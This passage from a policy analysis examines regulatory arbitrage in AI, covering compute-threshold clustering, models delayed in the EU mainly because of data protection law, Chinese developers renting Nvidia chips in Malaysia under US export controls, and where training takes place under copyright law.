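Alvero and colleagues estimate that the rules cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profits at the lower threshold and another 0.11% at the higher one. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year. Industry surveys produced much larger figures, 1.8% of profits in one and 9.9% in another, but banks had an interest in high numbers because they were lobbying for relief. AI developers have the same interest when they describe the burden of safety rules.

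Because the cost is so modest, shrinking is worthwhile only for banks close to the threshold. By these estimates, banks that would otherwise have had up to about $11 billion in assets cut back to $10 billion, while larger banks accepted the rules. Output at firms that depend on bank loans fell by about 0.02%. That estimate excludes nonbank lenders. If borrowers turned to them, less output would be lost, but risk could move to companies with lighter supervision.

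Banks also changed how they lent. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly. *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (2026) found that banks that crossed the $10 billion threshold charged small businesses more and offered them smaller, shorter loans. Customers therefore bore part of the cost even when banks did not avoid the rules.

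### Lending across borders

Arbitrage across borders has to be measured differently, because there is no size scale on which cases can cluster. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) compares the growth of lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007 with surveys of each country's banking rules. It adjusts for factors including income, distance, shared language and the quality of legal institutions.

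Banks moved money from strictly regulated countries to lightly regulated ones. Foreign lending to the country with the loosest limits on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than lending to the country with the tightest limits, a large difference given average growth of 2.9%. Outflows also tended to grow faster after a bank's home country tightened its rules. Banks from stricter countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

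Differences in regulation had a much stronger effect on capital flows when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Houston and colleagues acknowledge that governments may change their rules in response to those flows, but the results held up in several tests designed to address this.

Their data do not show whether the movement made capital markets more efficient by freeing banks from wasteful rules or let banks take excessive risks. The parallel with AI is also limited, because the main EU and Chinese rules apply wherever a developer trains its model.

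### AI models around 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The research institute Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos put the number at around 20. The first publicly known model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). On the list of 33, the only other model estimated to be above 10^26 is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

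Only projections are available for late 2026, not a comparable list. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI gives a figure for 25 of the 33 models. Grouped by doublings of compute, they are distributed as follows:

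| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1–2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2–4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4–8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 8 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| More than 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
| At least 10^25, but no figure | 8 |

Six models lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. If developers were avoiding the threshold, there should be a gap there. The list leaves out smaller models, so an excess below the threshold would not show up, but Epoch AI mentions several models that came close, including Meta's Llama 3 70B and its video model Movie Gen. Meta probably wasn't avoiding the threshold with those two, since it also trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

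There is also no cluster below 10^26 FLOP. The nearest model under that threshold is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Grok-3 was released only weeks later, but xAI almost certainly began training it while the order was in force. The model used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips 53 days at 10^15 operations per second each.

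These findings provide little evidence about the rules that apply now. Every model on the list predates the EU's duties, which began in August 2025, and California's, which began in January 2026. Developers could have anticipated the EU rules, but they had less reason to avoid a duty that had not begun.

No published study appears to have tested AI models for clustering below a legal threshold. A developer's statement that it had sized a training run to stay under a threshold would be more direct evidence than clustering. Epoch AI's notes on the 33 models cite company statements about cost and computing, but none about a legal limit. This is only weak evidence that developers did not size runs this way, because the notes are meant to justify the estimates, not to explain developers' choices.

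### Errors larger than the effect

Developers seldom disclose training compute, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three main methods. If a developer reports the number of chips and the training time, researchers multiply the two by the chips' speed and by the share of that speed achieved, typically 30% to 50%. If it reports the model's size and the amount of training text, they can calculate the number of operations. Otherwise they infer compute from benchmark scores.

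When Epoch AI checked the third method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold. Even records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three.

The effect to be measured is smaller than that. In the earlier worked example with a $20 million compliance cost, avoiding the threshold was worthwhile only for runs planned at up to 1.26 times the threshold. Garicano and colleagues could see the French bulge because their staff numbers were typically off by only about 12%. When they simulated errors of roughly 65%, the bulge became almost impossible to see.

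A single assumption can move a model's estimated training compute across a legal threshold. Inflection AI said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI instead recorded 10^25 FLOP, because the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the plausible range is 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which covers almost the whole gap between the European and American thresholds.

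There are also few models to count. At about ten models per doubling of compute, roughly three would normally fall between 1 and 1.26 times the threshold. That range would be empty if every developer avoided it, but it would also be empty by chance about one time in twenty. If only half of developers avoided it, the effect would be undetectable even with perfect compute figures. Clustering will be easier to detect as more models are released, although the compute estimates may not improve.

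The database also counts compute slightly differently from the law. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately, while the EU and the American states add it to the total. A model that crosses the EU threshold only through later training, as Larch's did, could therefore stay below it in the database.

### Other reasons to train a smaller model

Cost is the most obvious reason, other than regulation, for a model to fall below a compute threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and a company with that budget could not afford a run ten times larger. Developers also build small models because they are cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably all took less than 10^25 FLOP to train because of their size.

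Chip supply is a more likely limit for Chinese developers because of American export controls. Two of the six models just above 10^25 are Chinese (Zhipu's GLM-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra), and neither company had a domestic legal reason to stop near that figure.

The move towards reinforcement learning is another possible reason, since it lets a developer improve a model without a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI estimates that leading developers' training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but in September 2026 it still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok-3 used in early 2025. Reinforcement learning and secrecy could explain the stalled record equally well, but avoiding the American threshold could not, because Grok 4 used about five times that much compute.

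These reasons would not normally produce a cluster at one exact figure, but a preference for round numbers might. Both legal thresholds are powers of ten, and developers may round the figures they report. In November 2023, nine months before the AI Act came into force, Inflection AI announced a training run of exactly 10^25 FLOP. A sound test would therefore need a comparison at a round number that triggers no duties under the main EU, American or Chinese rules, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, like the $20 billion comparison for banks.

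The European Commission could test for clustering better than outsiders can, because developers must notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. Those notifications could show whether unusually few models fall just above the threshold. To find out whether unusually many fall just below it, the Commission would have to ask developers for compute figures that they are not required to volunteer.

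## Release records: models delayed or withheld in Europe

Developers rarely reveal how much compute they used, but the dates and locations of their model releases are public. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never reached them.

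Compared with the US, 11% of releases came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, which together nearly match the 68 cases in the study. The 68 therefore probably include some models twice, once for each market, and there may not be many more than 41 separate models. The rates also combine late models with missing ones, so the share of models never released in the EU is below 11%.

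Meta had the highest rates of delayed or withheld releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The EU average for all four companies is 11%, so if Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, the other three would average about 6%.

Delays have become rarer. Between January and May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe, although they offered several models only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that the companies have turned from research laboratories into businesses with proper legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere. They add that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

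### Why data protection law leads

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly, though not necessarily solely, to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three cases are in neither group.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with information about identifiable people, which can include posts and photographs that a developer collects from the internet. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models.

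In 2024 Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn delayed or suspended generative AI launches in the EU while regulators questioned how the companies trained their models, according to *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024). That September the Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google's use of Europeans' personal data to develop its PaLM 2 model. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its regulator often takes the lead. Regulators mostly worked case by case, which made it hard for a company to predict how they would treat its own model.

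The UK is a useful comparison because it kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU. Meta, for example, resumed its plans to launch its Meta AI assistant in the UK after talks with the British regulator, while the EU launch remained on hold. GovAI's researchers think the EU's higher rate probably reflects more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. Based on market size alone, the UK would have the higher rate, because developers lose less by skipping a smaller market.

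The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed or blocked any release, a result Figueiredo (2026) reported under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But this is weak evidence about the Act's future effect, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

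People had blamed the AI Act before those duties began. In a November 2024 article on delayed AI products, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI's to the AI Act and Meta's to the GDPR. Two months later, a commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European regulation for the absence of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, from both the EU and the UK. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot explain Sora's absence there.

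Press coverage also overstated the study's findings. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) wrote that the study showed data protection rules "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers measured release dates, not how many Europeans used AI. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study quoted in the article, said that regulation led companies to "sometimes" delay or withhold models.

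### Claude 3 Opus

When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, businesses in the EU could use it through the API on the same day as American ones, but consumers there had to wait 71 days for the web app. This was the only time in GovAI's data that the EU had to wait for the model then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

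The GDPR may explain the split between API and chatbot releases. It places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor" that handles data for someone else. A company that runs a public chatbot is normally the controller of what users type. When a European bank builds a service on an API, the bank is usually the controller and the developer mostly follows the bank's instructions. Opening the API first therefore takes less legal preparation.

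During the 71 days before Anthropic launched its own app in the EU, a person in Paris could still have used Claude 3 Opus through another company's product. The record shows that access shifted from one release channel to another, but it is poor evidence of arbitrage, because the GDPR still applied to European businesses using the API and Anthropic eventually launched the app. Recording only whether a model had reached the EU would have missed the delay, and the model would have seemed unavailable in a count based only on web apps.

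### Meta's models and licences that exclude Europe

In July 2024, Meta decided not to release a multimodal (image and text) Llama model in the EU. Axios reported that Meta's complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not about the AI Act, which fits GovAI's finding on why models are delayed or withheld. Meta still planned to release the model in the UK and to offer Europeans a text-only model.

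Meta carried out the decision through its licence. The Llama 3.2 licence, published in September 2024, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but not from end users of products that contain those models. The Llama 4 licence, published in 2025, contains the same restriction and exemption.

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat, set stricter terms for HunyuanVideo, a video generator it released in December 2024. The model's community licence does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and it also forbids using the model's output there. A studio in Texas that made an advertisement with HunyuanVideo could not show it in Germany under the licence.

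This difference could matter under the AI Act. A developer that clearly excludes the EU market would pass its duties to whoever sells the product there, and Tencent's wording comes much closer than Meta's to such an exclusion. But Tencent's clause gives no reason for the exclusion, and the UK, which it also excludes, has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the licence may not be a response to that law alone.

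A licence that excludes Europe is also a weak barrier. Anyone can download the files from a public website, and a hobbyist in Lisbon who ignores the terms is unlikely to be sued. Large companies are much more likely to comply, because their lawyers read licences and their customers ask about them. The exclusion therefore keeps the model from European businesses but not from individuals who ignore the terms, including any who want to misuse it.

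Meta has since moved towards compliance. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that by July 2026 Meta had published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires for a newer model, Muse Spark. According to the summary, Meta trained Muse Spark on images, audio, video and user data, the combination that had caused the most trouble in Europe. The Act requires a summary only for models on the EU market, so Meta presumably means to offer Muse Spark there.

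### Italy's ChatGPT block

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had collected data unlawfully and had no system for checking ages, so children might see unsuitable material (Kikuchi, 2024, *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*). OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after saying it had "addressed or clarified" the authority's concerns.

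The ChatGPT block in Italy came close to a natural experiment, because it began suddenly while people in neighbouring countries could still use the service. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block, then recovered.

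Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on Google searches and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to find a likely reason for the recovery. For each, they compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its pattern before the block. Interest in tools for getting around internet restrictions was much higher in the real Italy. The data do not show what any one person did after searching, but the timing and the return of output both suggest that many users regained access.

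Kikuchi, by contrast, fitted a statistical model to counts of invalid web requests, which fell during the period he studied, and interpreted the result as evidence that users could not get access. This is weaker evidence than Kreitmeir and Raschky's, because a count of invalid requests does not reveal whether someone reached ChatGPT by another route. Kikuchi also blames EU regulation of generative AI, although the AI Act did not yet exist and the order came from one national authority applying data protection law.

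OpenAI withdrew its service from Italy and then changed it. During the withdrawal, users in Italy who connected through another country still gave OpenAI personal data, so the risk that worried the authority continued. It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of arranging this, because geographic blocks are easy to get round even when a developer imposes them in good faith.

### Grok 4.5 and releases since the study

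The best evidence that the AI Act itself delayed a model comes from just after GovAI's data end. On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) launched Grok 4.5 but not in the EU, Axios reported. The trade magazine cloudmagazin (2026) reported that the model was unavailable there both in the company's own products and through its API, and attributed this to the AI Act.

An apparent staff member gave a more specific explanation on the support forum of Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceXAI had recently acquired. In the thread *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, they blamed "notification requirements under the EU AI Act" and promised European access within weeks.

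This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The duty to notify the Commission usually arises long before launch, and the Act doesn't require a developer to wait for permission. If Grok 4.5 was above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, SpaceXAI could have notified the Commission months earlier and launched everywhere on the same day. Without the rule, the model would probably have launched in Europe at the same time, but the company's own timetable may have made the delay necessary.

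Maynard found that by 23 July SpaceXAI had published its first training-data summary under the AI Act, covering Grok 4.5. The company seems to have spent at least part of the delay on paperwork the law requires. A late launch followed by compliance is close to what lawmakers wanted, even if it annoyed European customers.

Other recent restrictions came from the US government. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 widely the next day, after the Trump administration had asked for a limited release. GovAI's researchers cite the US order that made Anthropic take Mythos and Fable offline, and think US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

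There is still little evidence from the period since August, when the Commission gained its power to fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 model in September, after a process that began in the spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. This case reveals little about ordinary releases because it concerns one public body's access.

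### How far to trust the causes

GovAI attributed 56 of its 68 cases to regulation, and at least 22 of those attributions would have to be wrong for regulation to lose its majority. Random mistakes are unlikely to be that numerous. A shared bias is a greater worry, because the researchers relied on public sources. A company gains sympathy and political leverage by publicly blaming privacy law for a delay, but nothing by admitting that it ran out of chips or that the product was not ready.

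The comparison with the UK reduces this worry somewhat, because a shortage of chips or an unfinished product would probably delay a model in both markets, and the EU had more delays. Language support is an exception, since a model that works well only in English can launch in Britain before France. Meta's high rate is harder to interpret. Its models may raise more data protection problems because it has billions of users' posts and photographs to train on, but it has also campaigned vocally against EU rules.

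The sample covers only four American companies and leaves out Apple, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and every Chinese and European developer. The data therefore don't include Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from European iPhones, or Grok 4.5. The study is a technical report that received extensive comments but no formal peer review.

Release dates also don't reflect some effects of regulation. If a company postpones a worldwide launch until its European paperwork is ready, the model comes out everywhere on the same day and the delay doesn't appear in the data. A company might also release a model in Europe on time but with some features removed.

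### Is withdrawal arbitrage?

Keeping a model out of Europe is not normally arbitrage because the developer gives up its customers there, as Lancieri and colleagues argue. How this affects the risk still depends on the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

Withdrawing a product from Europe removes most of the risk of harm from using it, such as a chatbot giving Italian children unsuitable material. It does not undo privacy harms from training, because the model was still trained on Europeans' data. If a company trained on photographs of people in Madrid and sold the model only in America, those people would lose privacy and get nothing in return. Selling only outside Europe would probably not have freed Meta from the GDPR, since its European headquarters is in Dublin and the law covers its European users' data wherever it sells the model.

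Harms that cross borders are the hardest case. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which examines how the UK should regulate AI, warns that companies may leave the British market if they face requirements they do not already meet. Strict rules might deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. A criminal in another country could use a model to attack a hospital in Leeds whether or not its developer had British customers. The developer's withdrawal would not be arbitrage, however, because it would also lose those customers.

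A licence like Llama 4's comes closest to arbitrage, because the model still reaches Europeans inside foreign products. The restriction mostly affects European developers. Meta loses little, because it gives the weights away and earns its money elsewhere. But Meta probably doesn't escape any duties under the AI Act, since it would still count as the model's provider.

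## Case reports: training moved to another country

A developer that moves its training abroad can keep selling to the same customers, which makes the move a better candidate for regulatory arbitrage than withholding a model from Europe and losing the customers there. Few AI laws give developers a reason to move training, because most apply regardless of where it happens. The best-documented moves are instead responses to American export controls on chips.

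### Renting chips instead of buying them

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, and a year later it extended the ban to the A800 and H800, according to Asia Times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, fears that China could use the chips to train models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks.

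The controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that supplying computing power over a network did not fall under them, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a chip that stayed in Malaysia had not been exported to China, even if everyone using it was in Beijing.

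BIS narrowed the gap in November 2023. Since then, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, whatever the destination. A Chinese company therefore could not buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without American permission. It could still rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner, so the arbitrage depended as much on the legal difference between owning and renting as on the border.

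### Three reported cases

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. According to Asia Times, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so there were probably about 2,400 chips in total. The newspaper thought that the arrangement broke no law, though a Malaysian ministry looked into it. No American rule forbade the rental, so it was not evasion in the sense of breaking a rule that applies, although the OECD incident database entry *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* calls it that.

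In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. The companies typically leased space in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. Neither company commented, and the article gave no figures for chips or models.

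The largest case became public in March 2026. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud, and the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal report. Even if each chip performed only 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over three days at full speed. Aolani had previously owned about $100 million of hardware, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026).

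This case is better sourced than the other two because companies commented on the record. An Nvidia spokesman told the Journal that the export rules allow cloud companies to operate outside controlled countries "by design". Aolani said it followed the rules and its customers did not own the chips. However, the Journal described a planned cluster, not a finished one.

In late 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training models on thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had brought in from Southeast Asian data centres. If the report is true, this was evasion rather than arbitrage, and the training did not move abroad, since DeepSeek used the chips in China.

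### The rule that Washington dropped

The Biden administration tried to close the rental gap in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips could go to the countries where Chinese companies were renting them. Eighteen allies would have been able to import the chips freely. About 120 other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, would have needed licences or special approval, and China and a few others would have remained largely shut out.

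The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered too broad and too hard to police. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications needed to put its non-enforcement policy into effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

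Dropping the diffusion rule left open a gap that already existed. ByteDance had been leasing H100 chips from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025, three months before the rule was due to take effect.

Beijing has pushed companies in the same direction. When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. The Decoder reports that China later approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, in January 2026. But the United States still bans sales to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Companies that rent chips in Malaysia avoid both governments' restrictions.

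Chinese data law, by contrast, bars companies from sending private data abroad, so a developer that customises a model with a Chinese client's data has to do that training in China.

### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at renting computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence.

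The rule has its own compute threshold, based on the power of the chips rather than the FLOP used in training. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 of them. At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 chips would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP at full speed, and more than a year at a more typical 40% of full speed. The rule therefore leaves room for smaller projects but makes it slow to train a leading model below the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster would be at least 48 times the threshold.

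According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to connected data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster among linked sites. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A large Chinese customer could not avoid the rule by moving to another country, because the licence requirement for serving such customers applies worldwide.

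The rule does not restrict computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users. This exemption may matter a great deal to ByteDance. The same chips can train language models, so BIS will depend on honest reports about how customers use them.

Wiley's lawyers think that the rule narrows the 2009 opinion but does not entirely reverse it. BIS still regulates the chip, and treats remote use as a reason to require a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export control law to remote access itself. The House passed it in January 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security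 Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Enforcement will depend partly on countries that profit from the rentals. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the new US chip export rule. He then asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips, because Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other foreign investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). China's commerce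 ministry has warned of unspecified countermeasures.

### How the chip cases fare on the three tests

The movement test is hard to apply because Southeast Asia's data centres were also growing for other reasons. The head of NTT Global Data Centers told Asia Times that many customers in the region prefer Southeast Asia to Hong Kong. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and would need foreign computing power to serve those users even without export controls. The total investment in Malaysia therefore doesn't measure how much training left China. The Financial Times report is more useful because it concerns the training of the companies' main models. The case it describes passes the test, but the report relies on two unnamed people.

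The evidence that US export controls caused the move is stronger. Offshore training rose after Washington restricted H20 exports, and companies rented chips abroad that they could not legally import. DeepSeek, a rough comparison, had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, according to the Financial Times, and continued to train at home. Beijing's preference for domestic chips probably contributed to the move, but it can't explain why Chinese companies rented Blackwell chips that Washington would not let them buy.

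Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data centre company GDS, described to Asia Times an arrangement in which a company sends its data out of China, trains the model abroad and brings it back. This does not remove the danger that worried Washington, because the finished model is just as useful to China's military as one trained in Shanghai. Renting leaves Washington some control, because it can cut off a Malaysian data centre's supply of new chips, whereas it has little power over chips already in China. But cutting off the supply does not affect models that companies have already trained.

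Alibaba's and ByteDance's offshore training therefore passes all three tests and is the clearest known case of arbitrage by moving training. The engineers' trip to Kuala Lumpur probably passes too, on thinner evidence. ByteDance's planned cluster is a mixed case, because some of it would serve customers outside China. But none of these companies was avoiding a safety rule.

### Copyright and the place of training

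Developers have to copy text and images to train on them, and each country's copyright law generally governs only the copying done there. Japan and Singapore allow companies to copy works for this purpose under fairly generous conditions. EU law allows it unless the copyright holder has opted out. British law has allowed it without permission only for non-commercial research. A company could therefore gain a good deal by choosing where to train.

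The leading case is Getty Images v Stability AI, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had infringed copyright by bringing the finished model into the country.

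The judge rejected this argument, holding that a model's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs it was trained on, so the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over images that included imitations of its watermark, and later received permission to appeal on the copyright point. Under this judgment, a company that trains a model abroad on British photographs does not infringe copyright merely by importing the model to offer it in Britain.

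A week later, a Munich court took a different view in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. If that reasoning prevails, training abroad will offer less protection in Germany, because the copies would enter the country inside the model.

The Getty case shows a legal gap, but nothing in the judgment suggests that Stability had once trained in Britain or went abroad to avoid copyright law. Access to computing power is a simpler explanation for where it trained. The case therefore fails the movement and cause tests, but it passes the risk test because a British photographer loses as much when the copying happens in Virginia as when it happens in London.

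Article 53 of the EU's AI Act addresses this gap by requiring every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. According to Recital 106, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no developer gains an advantage in the European market from looser copyright standards elsewhere.

The Act requires only that developers have a copyright policy, and the Commission enforces that requirement. If a developer training in Texas ignored a photographer's opt-out, the photographer would still have difficulty suing under EU copyright law, because the copying happened outside the EU. But a developer that wants European customers can no longer avoid addressing opt-outs just by training elsewhere.

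### Safety rules and data centres abroad

There appears to be no documented case of a developer moving its training to avoid an AI safety rule. This is unsurprising, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 depends on where training takes place. The absence of cases is only modest evidence about the future, since SB 53 has applied for less than a year and new data centres take years to plan and build.

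The projects that look most like attempts to escape regulation are in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it as part of a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. The stated reasons were energy, investment and diplomacy. The Emirates have money and electricity to offer, and Washington wanted its partners to use American instead of Chinese technology.

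The American government also had more say over this project than over a data centre in Texas, because the chips needed export licences. According to The Decoder, the government had already used this power in 2024 to make G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. If G42 had refused, it would have risked losing its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

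The Gulf projects fail the movement test because the capacity in Abu Dhabi is in addition to the roughly ten gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners were planning in the United States at the same time. They also fail the cause test for safety rules, because training in Abu Dhabi would not remove OpenAI's duties in the EU or California. The risk test therefore hardly applies.

Companies' stated reasons for building abroad deserve some suspicion. A company that cites "energy" may want faster permits and grid connections as well as cheaper electricity. If so, it may be avoiding planning or environmental rules, which is a different kind of arbitrage. OpenAI cited cheap hydropower and a cool climate for the site it announced in northern Norway in July 2025. That plan is harder to interpret as arbitrage because Norway applies most of the EU's single-market law.

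### Moving the company

In March 2025 Manus, a start-up founded in China, launched an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Within months it moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. The agent relied largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the move affected where Manus did business more than where models were trained.

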